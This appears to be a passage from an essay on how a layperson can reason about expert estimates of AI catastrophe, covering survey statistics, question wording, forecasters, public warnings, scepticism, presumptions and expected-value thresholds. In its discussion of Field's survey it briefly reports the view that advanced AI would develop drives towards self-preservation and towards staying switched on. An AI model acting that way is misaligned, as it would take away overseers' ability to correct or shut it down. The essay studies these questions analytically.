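The 2023 survey also has a mean, the ordinary average, and it was 16.2%, more than three times the median. A small invented sample shows how both can be correct. Suppose nine researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe:

0%, 1%, 2%, 3%, **5%**, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

The median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. The last two researchers account for three quarters of the sum of the estimates. If the most worried researcher had answered 8% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to about 8%, and the median would stay at 5%.

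A few changed answers can move the median a lot. If the researcher in the middle changed her answer from 5% to 10%, the median would double, while the mean would only rise to 16.8%. Something like this probably happened between the two surveys. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few of them say 7%. In 2023 at least half of those who got the question answered 5% or less. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. The median can double when only a few people in every hundred move from one round number to the next, and the mean rose by only about two points, to 18.3%. So although the median doubled, it is misleading to say that experts now think the risk is twice as high.

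If the schoolteacher thinks any of the nine researchers might be the one to trust, and has no idea which, she should use the mean. If she thinks the highest answers are mostly mistakes, or answers of 50% from people who meant that they had no idea, she should use the median, which limits their effect. A third method, averaging the odds on a logarithmic scale, gives zero for this sample because one researcher answered 0%. None of these methods is neutral about the most worried researchers, since the median ignores how worried they are and the mean lets them dominate. Whether they deserve that influence depends on whether their reasons are good, which the schoolteacher has declined to assess.

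She may not know which statistic she has, because IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports the 5% as the "mean prediction".

### How the wording moved the experts

Each respondent in 2023 saw only one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. Every respondent also saw a separate question about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked them to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

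| What researchers judged in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

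The second event can't be more likely than the first, because if people's inability to control AI causes a catastrophe, then AI advances have caused one. Yet the researchers who read the second question gave higher answers on average, by a margin that chance would rarely produce between two random groups of this size. YouGov's respondents made the same mistake when they reported more concern about a nuclear war ending humanity than about humanity ending at all. Describing how a disaster would happen seems to make it easier to believe in, even for people who work in the field.

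The last row shows the opposite pattern. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and respondents had to assume that the machines would exist, so their answers should have been higher than those to the first question, but the mean was seven points lower. People shown a list of outcomes tend to give each one a share of the probability, as in the experiments about the hottest day of the week, and most of the outcomes on this list were not catastrophes. That could explain the lower mean, though Grace and colleagues did not test it.

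Experts were at least as sensitive to how the question was asked when they estimated dates. They expected an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 that machines could do every *occupation*. Half the experts gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. For machines that could do every task, the first group expected an even chance after 34 years, and the second after 17.

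Laypeople's estimates can depend much more on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in two formats, one of which included examples of the odds of rare events. The answers differed by close to a factor of a million. Grace and colleagues think that numerical training may protect AI researchers from an effect of that size.

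### Other people with a claim to be experts

People who publish AI papers know how the systems work, but most of them don't study catastrophes. AI safety researchers do, and they are far more worried. In February 2026, before a gathering of leading people in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees agreed to share their estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

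People in the AI safety community know the argument for catastrophe best, but many of them went into the field because the argument convinced them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the community as a small world, in which two of the prominent people quoted are married to each other, and says that others still strongly dispute many of its premises. If the schoolteacher tallies the community's opinions, she may be counting one opinion many times. People who publish AI papers are not a neutral sample either. Kestin and Soares suggest that those who choose a career in building AI may be inclined to think its dangers manageable, but that seeing the technical difficulties up close could raise their estimates of the risk.

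Another option is to go by superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually on political and economic questions that had an answer within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various threats in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and paid participants for persuading one another as well as for forecasting. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of direct argument between the two groups barely narrowed the gap.

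The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round of questions from May and June 2026. One question was about the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an event caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

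| Who answered | What they judged | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| People in AI safety and related fields, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
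| Panel of AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% |
| Panel of AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% |

The rows describe different events. An epidemic made with the help of AI that killed a billion people would count in the panel's row, but it would not be extinction and might not permanently disempower anyone. If AI systems took control for good without killing many people, that would count in the row for published AI researchers but not in the panel's. To use the last two rows, the schoolteacher also has to decide how fast AI will improve, which is itself a technical question.

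The word "catastrophic" can mean much less than this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. But the study counted either a million deaths or the loss of \$100 billion as catastrophic, so a cyberattack that cost that much and killed nobody would qualify. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives the threshold correctly, but mentions the study just after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, and presents the study as less alarming. A reader who remembers only "10%" and "catastrophic" will have confused two very different claims.

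Faced with this, a person might ask a chatbot instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human researchers. Developers train language models on overlapping collections of human writing, including reports of these same surveys, so the models are likely to share errors, and their agreement doesn't amount to agreement among 241 experts. Someone who asks a chatbot gets a plausible summary of the surveys but doesn't learn their most important finding, which is how much the researchers disagree.

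### Why the experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from one AI conference, and 111 (10%) replied. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and how familiar they were with certain ideas from machine learning and AI safety.

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Agreement with the statement about turning AIs off averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale among academics and 1.29 among safety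 researchers. The clusters overlapped on some points, since 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many of these experts did not know the argument that the schoolteacher heard in the lecture. One of its main ideas is instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because those things help with almost any goal. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of the idea or had only heard its name. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The respondents who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

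A worried reader may be right to discount the calm experts for not having looked into the matter. In the 2023 survey, too, researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities. But worried people read about what worries them, which could also explain why experts who know the concepts are more worried. People who can define the key terms of ancient-astronaut theory probably believe in it more than the average archaeologist does. The concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning, which gives a calm reader an excuse to discount them. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme, so the survey provides little evidence of how representative their views are.

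When the schoolteacher adopts the typical researcher's answer, she imagines that researchers have assessed the argument for her, as archaeologists assessed Velikovsky's. Field's results indicate that some have, but that many have done roughly what she did and are going by a general sense of how technology behaves. Their sense is better informed than hers, but it isn't an assessment of the argument in the lecture.

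### One figure, several headlines

If she settles on 5% all the same, a columnist can accurately write that experts think AI catastrophe unlikely, and a campaigner can accurately write that experts see a one in twenty chance of it. The word "unlikely" is also vague. On the scale that Kestin and Soares gave their audience, it meant 5 to 20%. On one of AI Impacts' own scales it meant 10 to 40%, which would put 5% below "unlikely". Someone who remembers only the word could later take it to mean anything from 5% to 40%, or forget that there was a number.

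Both versions also suggest that experts agree. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out how widely the December 2024 answers varied. A quarter of the researchers gave about 1% or less, a quarter gave 25% or more, and some gave 100%. He accepts that laypeople can usually trust an expert consensus, but asks what they should do when there isn't one.

Experts can even be more optimistic about AI than the public. According to Portfolio, a 2025 study by the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers who were asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely.

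Researchers can be optimistic about AI in general and still think catastrophe has a substantial chance of happening. In 2023, 68% of those surveyed thought that machines better than humans at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So if the schoolteacher defers to experts, their general optimism doesn't by itself mean she should calm down.

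Experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or \$100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median member of the public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public seems more worried than experts about extinction, though. The median American gave it a 15% chance in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, but for the reasons given earlier, many of those answers may not have reflected actual beliefs. A person who replaces her own view with the experts' could therefore become more worried about large accidents and less worried about extinction.

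### Warnings with names attached

Few laypeople have read any of these surveys, but far more have heard of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The article's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

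Other warnings followed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in Time that there was about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). These figures are far above the typical survey answer. Comparing Hubinger's figure directly with the 10% from December 2024 understates the gap, because his covers ten years and the survey question had no time limit.

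The same news stories also included sceptics. Brown quotes Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, who objects that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. He also quotes Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, who thinks an attempt to build a virus that kills everyone would most likely fail at one of many delicate steps. But people who put the risk at about 1% don't make news by resigning from a company over it.

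The number of warnings a newspaper reader sees is a poor guide to what the profession as a whole believes. Of the 1,489 people whose answers AI Impacts combined in the 2024 survey, 26%, or about 387, gave at least a 25% chance of catastrophe. One newspaper could interview a different one of them every day for a year. Another could do the same with researchers who put the chance at 1% or less, so a reader's impression of expert opinion would depend on which newspaper she read.

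The warnings still have some value. People inside the leading companies have seen systems and test results that outsiders have not, and Portfolio notes that they are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts surveys, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. Resigning publicly is also a greater sacrifice than filling in a form. But the insiders who speak out are a selected group too. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. Its makers admit that the group is not representative, because they found people through their own contacts, mostly those with something to say agreed to take part,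 and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

The wider field may be moving in the same direction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In December 2024 the field was evenly split, with 34% saying they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed faster over the next five years and 34% if it progressed more slowly. The difference measures a change of mind only if both surveys asked similar people a similar question. Wanting to slow or stop development is also an opinion about what to do, and the schoolteacher can't work out a probability from it.

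### Whether anyone is qualified

A good objection to adopting any of these answers is that AI researchers are experts in building AI, and nobody has shown that this makes them good at predicting whether humanity will survive it. Grace and colleagues agree, writing that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among their respondents, that experts in other fields have often forecast badly, and that answers that change with the wording of the question can't be an accurate guide.

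The researchers' forecasts of AI progress give a further reason for doubt. In 2022 their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. About a year later that date had moved to 2047, and by December 2024 it was 2042. It is sensible to revise a forecast in light of new evidence, but an accurate forecast in 2022 would not have needed such large revisions, or two in the same direction. Forecasters outside the field have also been wrong. Kestin and Soares mention that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021.

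The usual reply is that no better-qualified group exists. Grace and colleagues make a slightly weaker claim, that AI researchers are among the best placed to make informed guesses, and that guesses are all anyone has. This is a reason not to ignore the surveys in favor of one's own hunch, which is even less informed, but it doesn't show that the researchers' answers are good. A meteorologist is the best person to ask whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but she can't do much better than someone who looks up how often it rains at that time of year.

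Averaging can help only to the extent that people's errors are independent, as with Condorcet's voters. AI researchers read the same papers, attend the same conferences and have only known a world in which humanity survived, so they may share some errors that averaging can't remove. Alexander could rely on the archaeologists because excavations regularly test what they say. AI researchers find out within days whether a new system works, but they have never found out whether an estimate of extinction was right, and nobody would be left to confirm one if extinction happened.

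The schoolteacher can learn something from the surveys even if the researchers are poor forecasters. If there were a simple, decisive reason why AI could not cause a catastrophe, most people who build AI would presumably know it, and half of them would not have given a probability of 10% or more. Few of them would have answered 1% if there were a decisive proof that it will. So she has reason to distrust anyone who tells her that experts know whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but she has no good way of getting a single figure from the spread of answers. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek retelling of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, calls the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys the best attempt so far at predicting whether AI will kill us all. The article's own best answer is that nobody knows, and its second best is that AI probably won't, but that the odds are worryingly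 high.

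## Saying "I don't know" and acting all the same

If the schoolteacher sincerely answers that nobody knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, she has suspended judgement. She seems to need no fallback, since she has taken no answer from her own past, from history, from her neighbours or from researchers. But if her bank offers her a better interest rate for locking up her savings until 2036, she has to either accept or leave the money where it is, without knowing whether a catastrophe will happen before then.

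### How a sceptic gets through the day

The ancient sceptics, philosophers who tried to live without holding beliefs, faced the same difficulty. Their opponents called it *apraxia*, or inactivity. *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) presents it as a dilemma in which a sceptic who applied his philosophy to daily life would do nothing, and one who acts has evidently abandoned it. *Ancient Skepticism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) notes that even walking out of a room without hitting the wall seems to involve beliefs.

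Sextus Empiricus gives the fullest surviving reply in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. He describes scepticism as the skill of setting an opposing argument against every argument until the two seem equally credible. The sceptic then neither affirms nor denies the conclusion. He had hoped to gain peace of mind by finding the truth, but peace of mind comes to him by accident when he stops deciding. Sextus compares him to the painter Apelles, who failed to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, threw his sponge at the picture in frustration, and saw that the mark looked like foam.

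Sextus has a reply that closely resembles Alexander's refusal to be argued out of the Early Bronze Age. When someone presents a theory he can't refute, Sextus points out that the theory existed before the founder of its school was born, though nobody had noticed it. An opposing theory may likewise exist now, undiscovered, so he should not agree yet. The schoolteacher could say this to the lecturer, and to the engineer who tells her that AI will stay under control.

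Sextus agrees that "we cannot remain wholly inactive", and says that the sceptic follows four guides. He uses his natural ability to perceive and think. Feelings such as hunger and thirst drive him to eat and drink. He observes the laws and customs of the place where he lives, and he practises whatever skills he has learned. He does all this without claiming that any of it is right. A sceptic who is ill takes the usual medicine because people take it and he learned to, without having concluded that it works.

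Most of these guides are no help on AI. Neither hunger nor knowing how to teach fractions helps the schoolteacher decide whether to write to her representative about a machine that nobody has built yet. She is left with custom, which in her town means saving for old age and leaving AI to the people who make it. She can act on that custom, but it doesn't give her a belief about AI.

The schoolteacher also differs from Sextus's sceptic in that she has stopped weighing the arguments. His sceptic goes on looking for the truth, unlike people who think they have found it and people who think nobody can. Even if the schoolteacher starts weighing the arguments again, she may find it hard to keep suspending judgement. David Hume thought that nobody could live by this philosophy for long because "nature is always too strong for principle". She may sincerely have no opinion on Sunday afternoon and be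 planning her granddaughter's eighteenth birthday on Monday, with no sense of having changed her mind.

### Staying where one is

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne had sayings from Sextus painted on the beams of his library. He wrote his *Apology for Raymond Sebond* while Catholics and Protestants were killing each other across France, and used sceptical arguments to decide which side to be on. He wrote that since he was not capable of choosing, he accepted other people's choice and stayed where God had put him, because otherwise he would roll about for ever. So he remained a Catholic, though the same reasoning would have kept him a Lutheran if he had been born in Saxony. He knew how much his religion depended on his birthplace, and remarked in the same essay that we are Christians in the way that we are Périgordians or Germans.

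René Descartes gave the idea its best-known form in his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He planned to reject every belief he could doubt, and he compared himself to a man who pulls down his house and needs somewhere to live while he rebuilds it. His provisional morality was to obey the laws and customs of his country, keep the religion of his childhood, and otherwise follow the most moderate opinions of the most sensible people around him. He supposed there were equally sensible people in Persia and China, but thought it more useful to follow those he lived among.

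Descartes preferred moderate opinions partly because, if he was wrong, he would have strayed less than if he had chosen one extreme when the other was right. But what counts as moderate on AI depends on the group. A 10% chance of catastrophe may be a moderate estimate among people who work on AI safety, but it would probably seem extreme to people in the schoolteacher's choir.

Descartes's next rule was that once he had adopted an opinion, however doubtful, he would follow it as firmly as if it were certain. He gave the example of travellers lost in a forest, who should walk in a straight line, even one chosen by chance, rather than wander about or stand still. They will at least arrive somewhere, probably somewhere better than the middle of a forest. This is good advice in a forest, because forests have edges, but it would be bad advice for travellers lost in fog on top of a cliff. People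 who disagree about AI disagree about which of these situations we are in.

Customs may also conflict. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. American law treated industrial chemicals differently. The Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but two years later a court threw out most of the ban because the agency had not done enough to justify it. A person who wants to treat AI in the customary way has to decide whether it is more like a drug or an industrial chemical.

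### Presumptions

In "On Presumption" (*Journal of Philosophy*, 1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit examined rules that tell people how to proceed when they lack an answer. A presumption rule, in her account, has this form: given that $p$ is the case, proceed as if $q$ were true, unless or until you have sufficient reason to believe that $q$ is not the case.

Many legal systems have such a rule for missing people. If nobody has heard from a man for seven years ($p$), the court proceeds as if he were dead ($q$), so his wife can remarry and his children can inherit. Nobody has to *believe* that he is dead, and if he returns, the presumption lapses. People also use presumptions outside court. In *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, Crummey (2025) gives the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. One should presume that the friend forgot, not that they meant to humiliate anyone.

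A presumption suits the schoolteacher because it gives her something to do without giving her a credence. But it always points in a particular direction, and somebody has to justify that direction without settling the question itself. Ullmann-Margalit discusses three kinds of ground:

- Likelihood. Most people who have been missing for seven years are in fact dead.
- The cost of each error. Courts presume innocence because punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.
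- Procedure. A rule may put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily get the evidence, or simply allow a case to end. If two people die in the same accident and nobody can tell who died first, English law generally treats the elder as having died first, so that the estates can be settled.

These grounds can conflict. Where most defendants are guilty, likelihood alone would favour a presumption of guilt, but we presume innocence because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Ullmann-Margalit points out that people have not always presumed innocence. In trials by ordeal or battle, the accused was punished unless he cleared himself.

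### Safe until shown dangerous, or dangerous until shown safe

Under the presumption "safe until shown dangerous", companies may build and release more capable AI systems until somebody gives sufficient reason to think the systems are dangerous. Under the competing presumption, "dangerous until shown safe", companies may not do so until somebody gives sufficient reason to think the systems are safe.

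Most inventions have not been disasters, so likelihood seems to favour presuming that AI is safe, but only if AI is like most inventions. The schoolteacher has no way to check that. Likelihood is the least useful of the grounds for someone who starts out not knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

One reason to presume that AI is dangerous is that wrongly presuming it safe could kill everyone, and nobody could correct that mistake. Wrongly presuming danger would also do considerable harm by losing or delaying AI's benefits. Some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, and a less careful country might build the systems first, but a delay can be ended. This reasoning needs a limit, though, because somebody can imagine a way for almost any new technology to kill everyone, and a presumption based only on the worst possible error would forbid nearly all of them.

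Procedural considerations also mostly favour presuming danger. The companies have the systems, the test results and the money for more tests, while a member of the public who suspects a danger has none of these. The difficulty with this presumption is that no number of tests can show for certain that a system is safe, although a single incident can show that it is dangerous.

The standard of proof matters as much as who has to meet it. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered people the option of stopping development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", a standard a company could meet by submitting to an evaluation. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked whether companies should have to *prove* their systems safe before release, which, taken literally, no company could do. Supporters of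 "safe until shown dangerous" have a similar problem. If they would give up that presumption only after a catastrophe, they would be too late to prevent it, so they need to say which smaller event would be enough.

Ullmann-Margalit later defended a different presumption, in favour of having more knowledge before acting. In a passage from 2000, quoted on the page *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, she says that defending it means defending the belief that following it will lead to better overall results in the long run than following its opposite. A court can justify the presumption of innocence this way because it hears thousands of cases, so the presumption can produce better results overall even if some verdicts are wrong. A presumption about extinction is much harder to defend by its long-run results, because a mistake in one direction would leave no later cases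 to make up for it.

People who simply announce that the burden of proof lies with the other side give no grounds. Sextus's reply to them was that if someone may assume a thing without proving it, an opponent who assumes the opposite deserves just as much belief.

The theologian Richard Whately argued in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) that there is a presumption in favour of every existing institution. Change is not good in itself, he reasoned, so whoever demands a change should show cause for it. He compared a defender of an institution who forgets this to a garrison that leaves its fortress to fight in the open field. By a presumption in favour of something, Whately meant that it stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, not that it is probable.

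How Whately's principle applies to AI depends on what counts as the existing institution, as with status quo bias. A company can say that present law leaves it free to build what it likes, and that people who want new restrictions must justify them. Its critics can say that humans have always run the world, and that a company trying to build machines better than people at everything is proposing the largest change in history. Both descriptions are accurate, and the principle doesn't determine which one to use. I find the critics' more natural, because a change in the law would be easier to reverse than the change the company is proposing.

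Whately also recognised a presumption against any claim that contradicts prevailing opinion, and he noticed that such presumptions can change sides. The first Christians had to make their case against established religions, but once Christianity was established, the burden of proof fell on its critics. In 2010 this presumption clearly counted against people who warned of AI catastrophe. It was no longer clear whom it counted against in September 2026, when only a quarter of Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all about a threat to human survival.

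### How likely is likely enough

The schoolteacher may be able to decide on some precautions without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, as long as she can tell whether it is likely *enough*. Suppose that a precaution costs $C$, that a catastrophe would cost $L$, and that the precaution would cut its probability $p$ by a fraction $r$. Without the precaution, the expected loss is $pL$. With it, she pays $C$ for certain and the expected loss falls to $p(1-r)L$. The precaution pays if

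$$pL > C + p(1-r)L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If the catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, and the precaution cuts the catastrophe's probability by a tenth, the threshold for acting is a probability of $1/(0.1 \times 1000)$, or 1%. Nearly all the medians in the expert surveys are above that, ranging from 2% to 25% depending on the question, so a person who relied on those surveys would not need to choose among them. Only the superforecasters' 0.38% is below it.

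The threshold moves a great deal with the other numbers, all of them invented here.

| Cost of precaution | Loss from catastrophe | Cut in probability | Precaution pays if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100%, so never |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A person who says "I don't know" often has a range in mind. If the schoolteacher would not be surprised by any figure from 0.1% to 30%, she should take a precaution that is worthwhile above a 0.01% chance and skip one that is worthwhile only above 50%. If the threshold is 1%, it falls within her range, so the range can't determine what she should do. Whether or not she takes the precaution, she will act like someone who has placed the chance on one side of 1%. She needn't believe that it is on that side, but she does need a presumption for or against the precaution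 in order to choose.

The effect of a precaution may be even harder to judge than the chance of catastrophe. Judging whether a safety rule would cut the danger by a tenth or by a thousandth takes technical knowledge. The rule could also increase the danger, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. In that case $r$ is negative, and the precaution isn't worth taking even if it costs nothing.

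### When the stakes are enormous

The formula gives strange results for her letter to her representative. Suppose the letter takes half an hour and has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If she counts only her own life, with perhaps 20 years left, she would lose about 117,000 waking hours, and the letter isn't worth half an hour even if catastrophe is otherwise certain. If she counts eight billion people with 40 years left on average, the letter is worth writing as soon as the chance of catastrophe exceeds about one in four million. If she also counts the people who might live in later centuries, the threshold falls so low that almost no amount of doubt would excuse her from writing.

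Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for the general problem that a large enough possible loss can dictate what you do, however small its probability. Nick Bostrom illustrated it in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks this extremely unlikely, so the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. An argument for AI precautions that works at any probability of catastrophe above zero is open to the same objection, because it could be used to justify almost any demand.

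The most direct reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny, so someone who acts on a 5% chance is not like Pascal. People also act sensibly on much smaller chances. Most of us wear a seat belt, though the risk of dying on an ordinary car journey is well below one in a million. In the letter example, the tiny number is the effect of one letter. The effect of one vote in a national election is also tiny, and few people call voters fanatics. This reply works only for people who have some reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or more. If the schoolteacher writes only because nobody can rule a catastrophe out, she is in Pascal's position.

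Others put a ceiling on how bad a loss can be. If no loss counts as more than a million times as bad as the precaution, then with $r$ at 10% the threshold never falls below one in 100,000. This ceiling also means that additional deaths stop mattering beyond some point, which many people find hard to accept when the loss is everyone.

An older proposal is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, because such a man does not worry about it. But the result depends on the length of time considered. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is well above Buffon's cut-off, while the chance in any single year is about one in 15,000, which is below it. A person who judged the risk one year at a time would therefore ignore it every year until 2100.

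I think the most convincing reply to the mugger is that a claim can have so little support that its opposite is just as likely. Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for handing over his wallet than for keeping it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Sextus would have recognised the argument. It helps the schoolteacher less, because it applies to her letter only if she has no idea whether slowing AI down would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Someone who has declined to assess any of the arguments about AI may be in that position.

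### How many people say they don't know

The share of people recorded as having no view varies widely between surveys. When YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, 13% were not sure in April 2023, as were 11% of 1,989 respondents in November. More people were undecided about a pause in AI development. In April 2023, 18% of YouGov's respondents neither supported nor opposed one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,064 adults, conducted by the research firm Public First for Politico in September 2026, 22% didn't know whether to pause AI development or continue it, while 48% favored a pause and 31% favored continuing.

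| Poll | What people judged | No view |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 13% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | The same | 11% |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Whether they support a six-month pause | 18% |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | Whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years | 20% |
| The Blaze, September 2026 | Whether to pause AI development or continue | 22% |
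| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned they are that AI could threaten human survival | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives | 13% |

Only 13% to 16% of Politico's respondents who voted for either main candidate in 2024 said they didn't know. The figure for all respondents was 22%, so the rest must have been undecided far more often, about a third of them if they made up two fifths of the sample. Experience with AI seems to matter too. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause, more likely to oppose it, and at least as likely to support it.

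The table shows uncertainty about extinction falling from 13% to 2% in three years. Some of the fall may be real, since far more people had heard of the danger by 2026, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. YouGov listed "not sure" as an answer, while Quinnipiac's 2% is only what remains after adding up the four levels of concern. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 13% had no opinion on whether AI would do more good or harm. People apparently find it easier to say how concerned they are than to choose between two opposing claims.

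Pollsters count these answers in different ways. Pew Research Center (2026) explains that when a question offers "not sure", its "no answer" category includes only people who skipped the question online or refused it by telephone. When the question doesn't offer "not sure", the category also includes telephone respondents who said they didn't know. Two "no answer" figures may therefore not be comparable.

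More people generally say "I don't know" when a survey offers that option, often many more. In an American experiment published in 1980, researchers asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the researchers began by asking whether they had one. So some of the opinions in any poll without a "not sure" option are probably made up on the spot, like the 50% that people write when they have no idea.

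People who tick "not sure" may still have an opinion. In 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues compared surveys with and without the option and found that offering it did not make the remaining answers more reliable. Respondents chose it more often if they were less educated, and more often when a question came late in the interview. The researchers concluded that many respondents use it to avoid the effort of working out what they think. Someone who ticks it may therefore have weighed both sides and suspended judgement, as Sextus did, or may never have thought about the subject, or may want to finish the survey.

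When a poll doesn't offer "not sure", the people who would have picked it may not split evenly between support and opposition. AI Impacts lists two YouGov results on a six-month pause. In one, 56% supported the pause and 20% opposed it, which leaves 24% unaccounted for. In the other, 80% supported it and 19% opposed it. If the results differ only because the first poll offered "not sure", nearly all the people who would have given that answer supported the pause when they had to choose. The list gives no reason for the difference, and the two polls may have differed in other ways.

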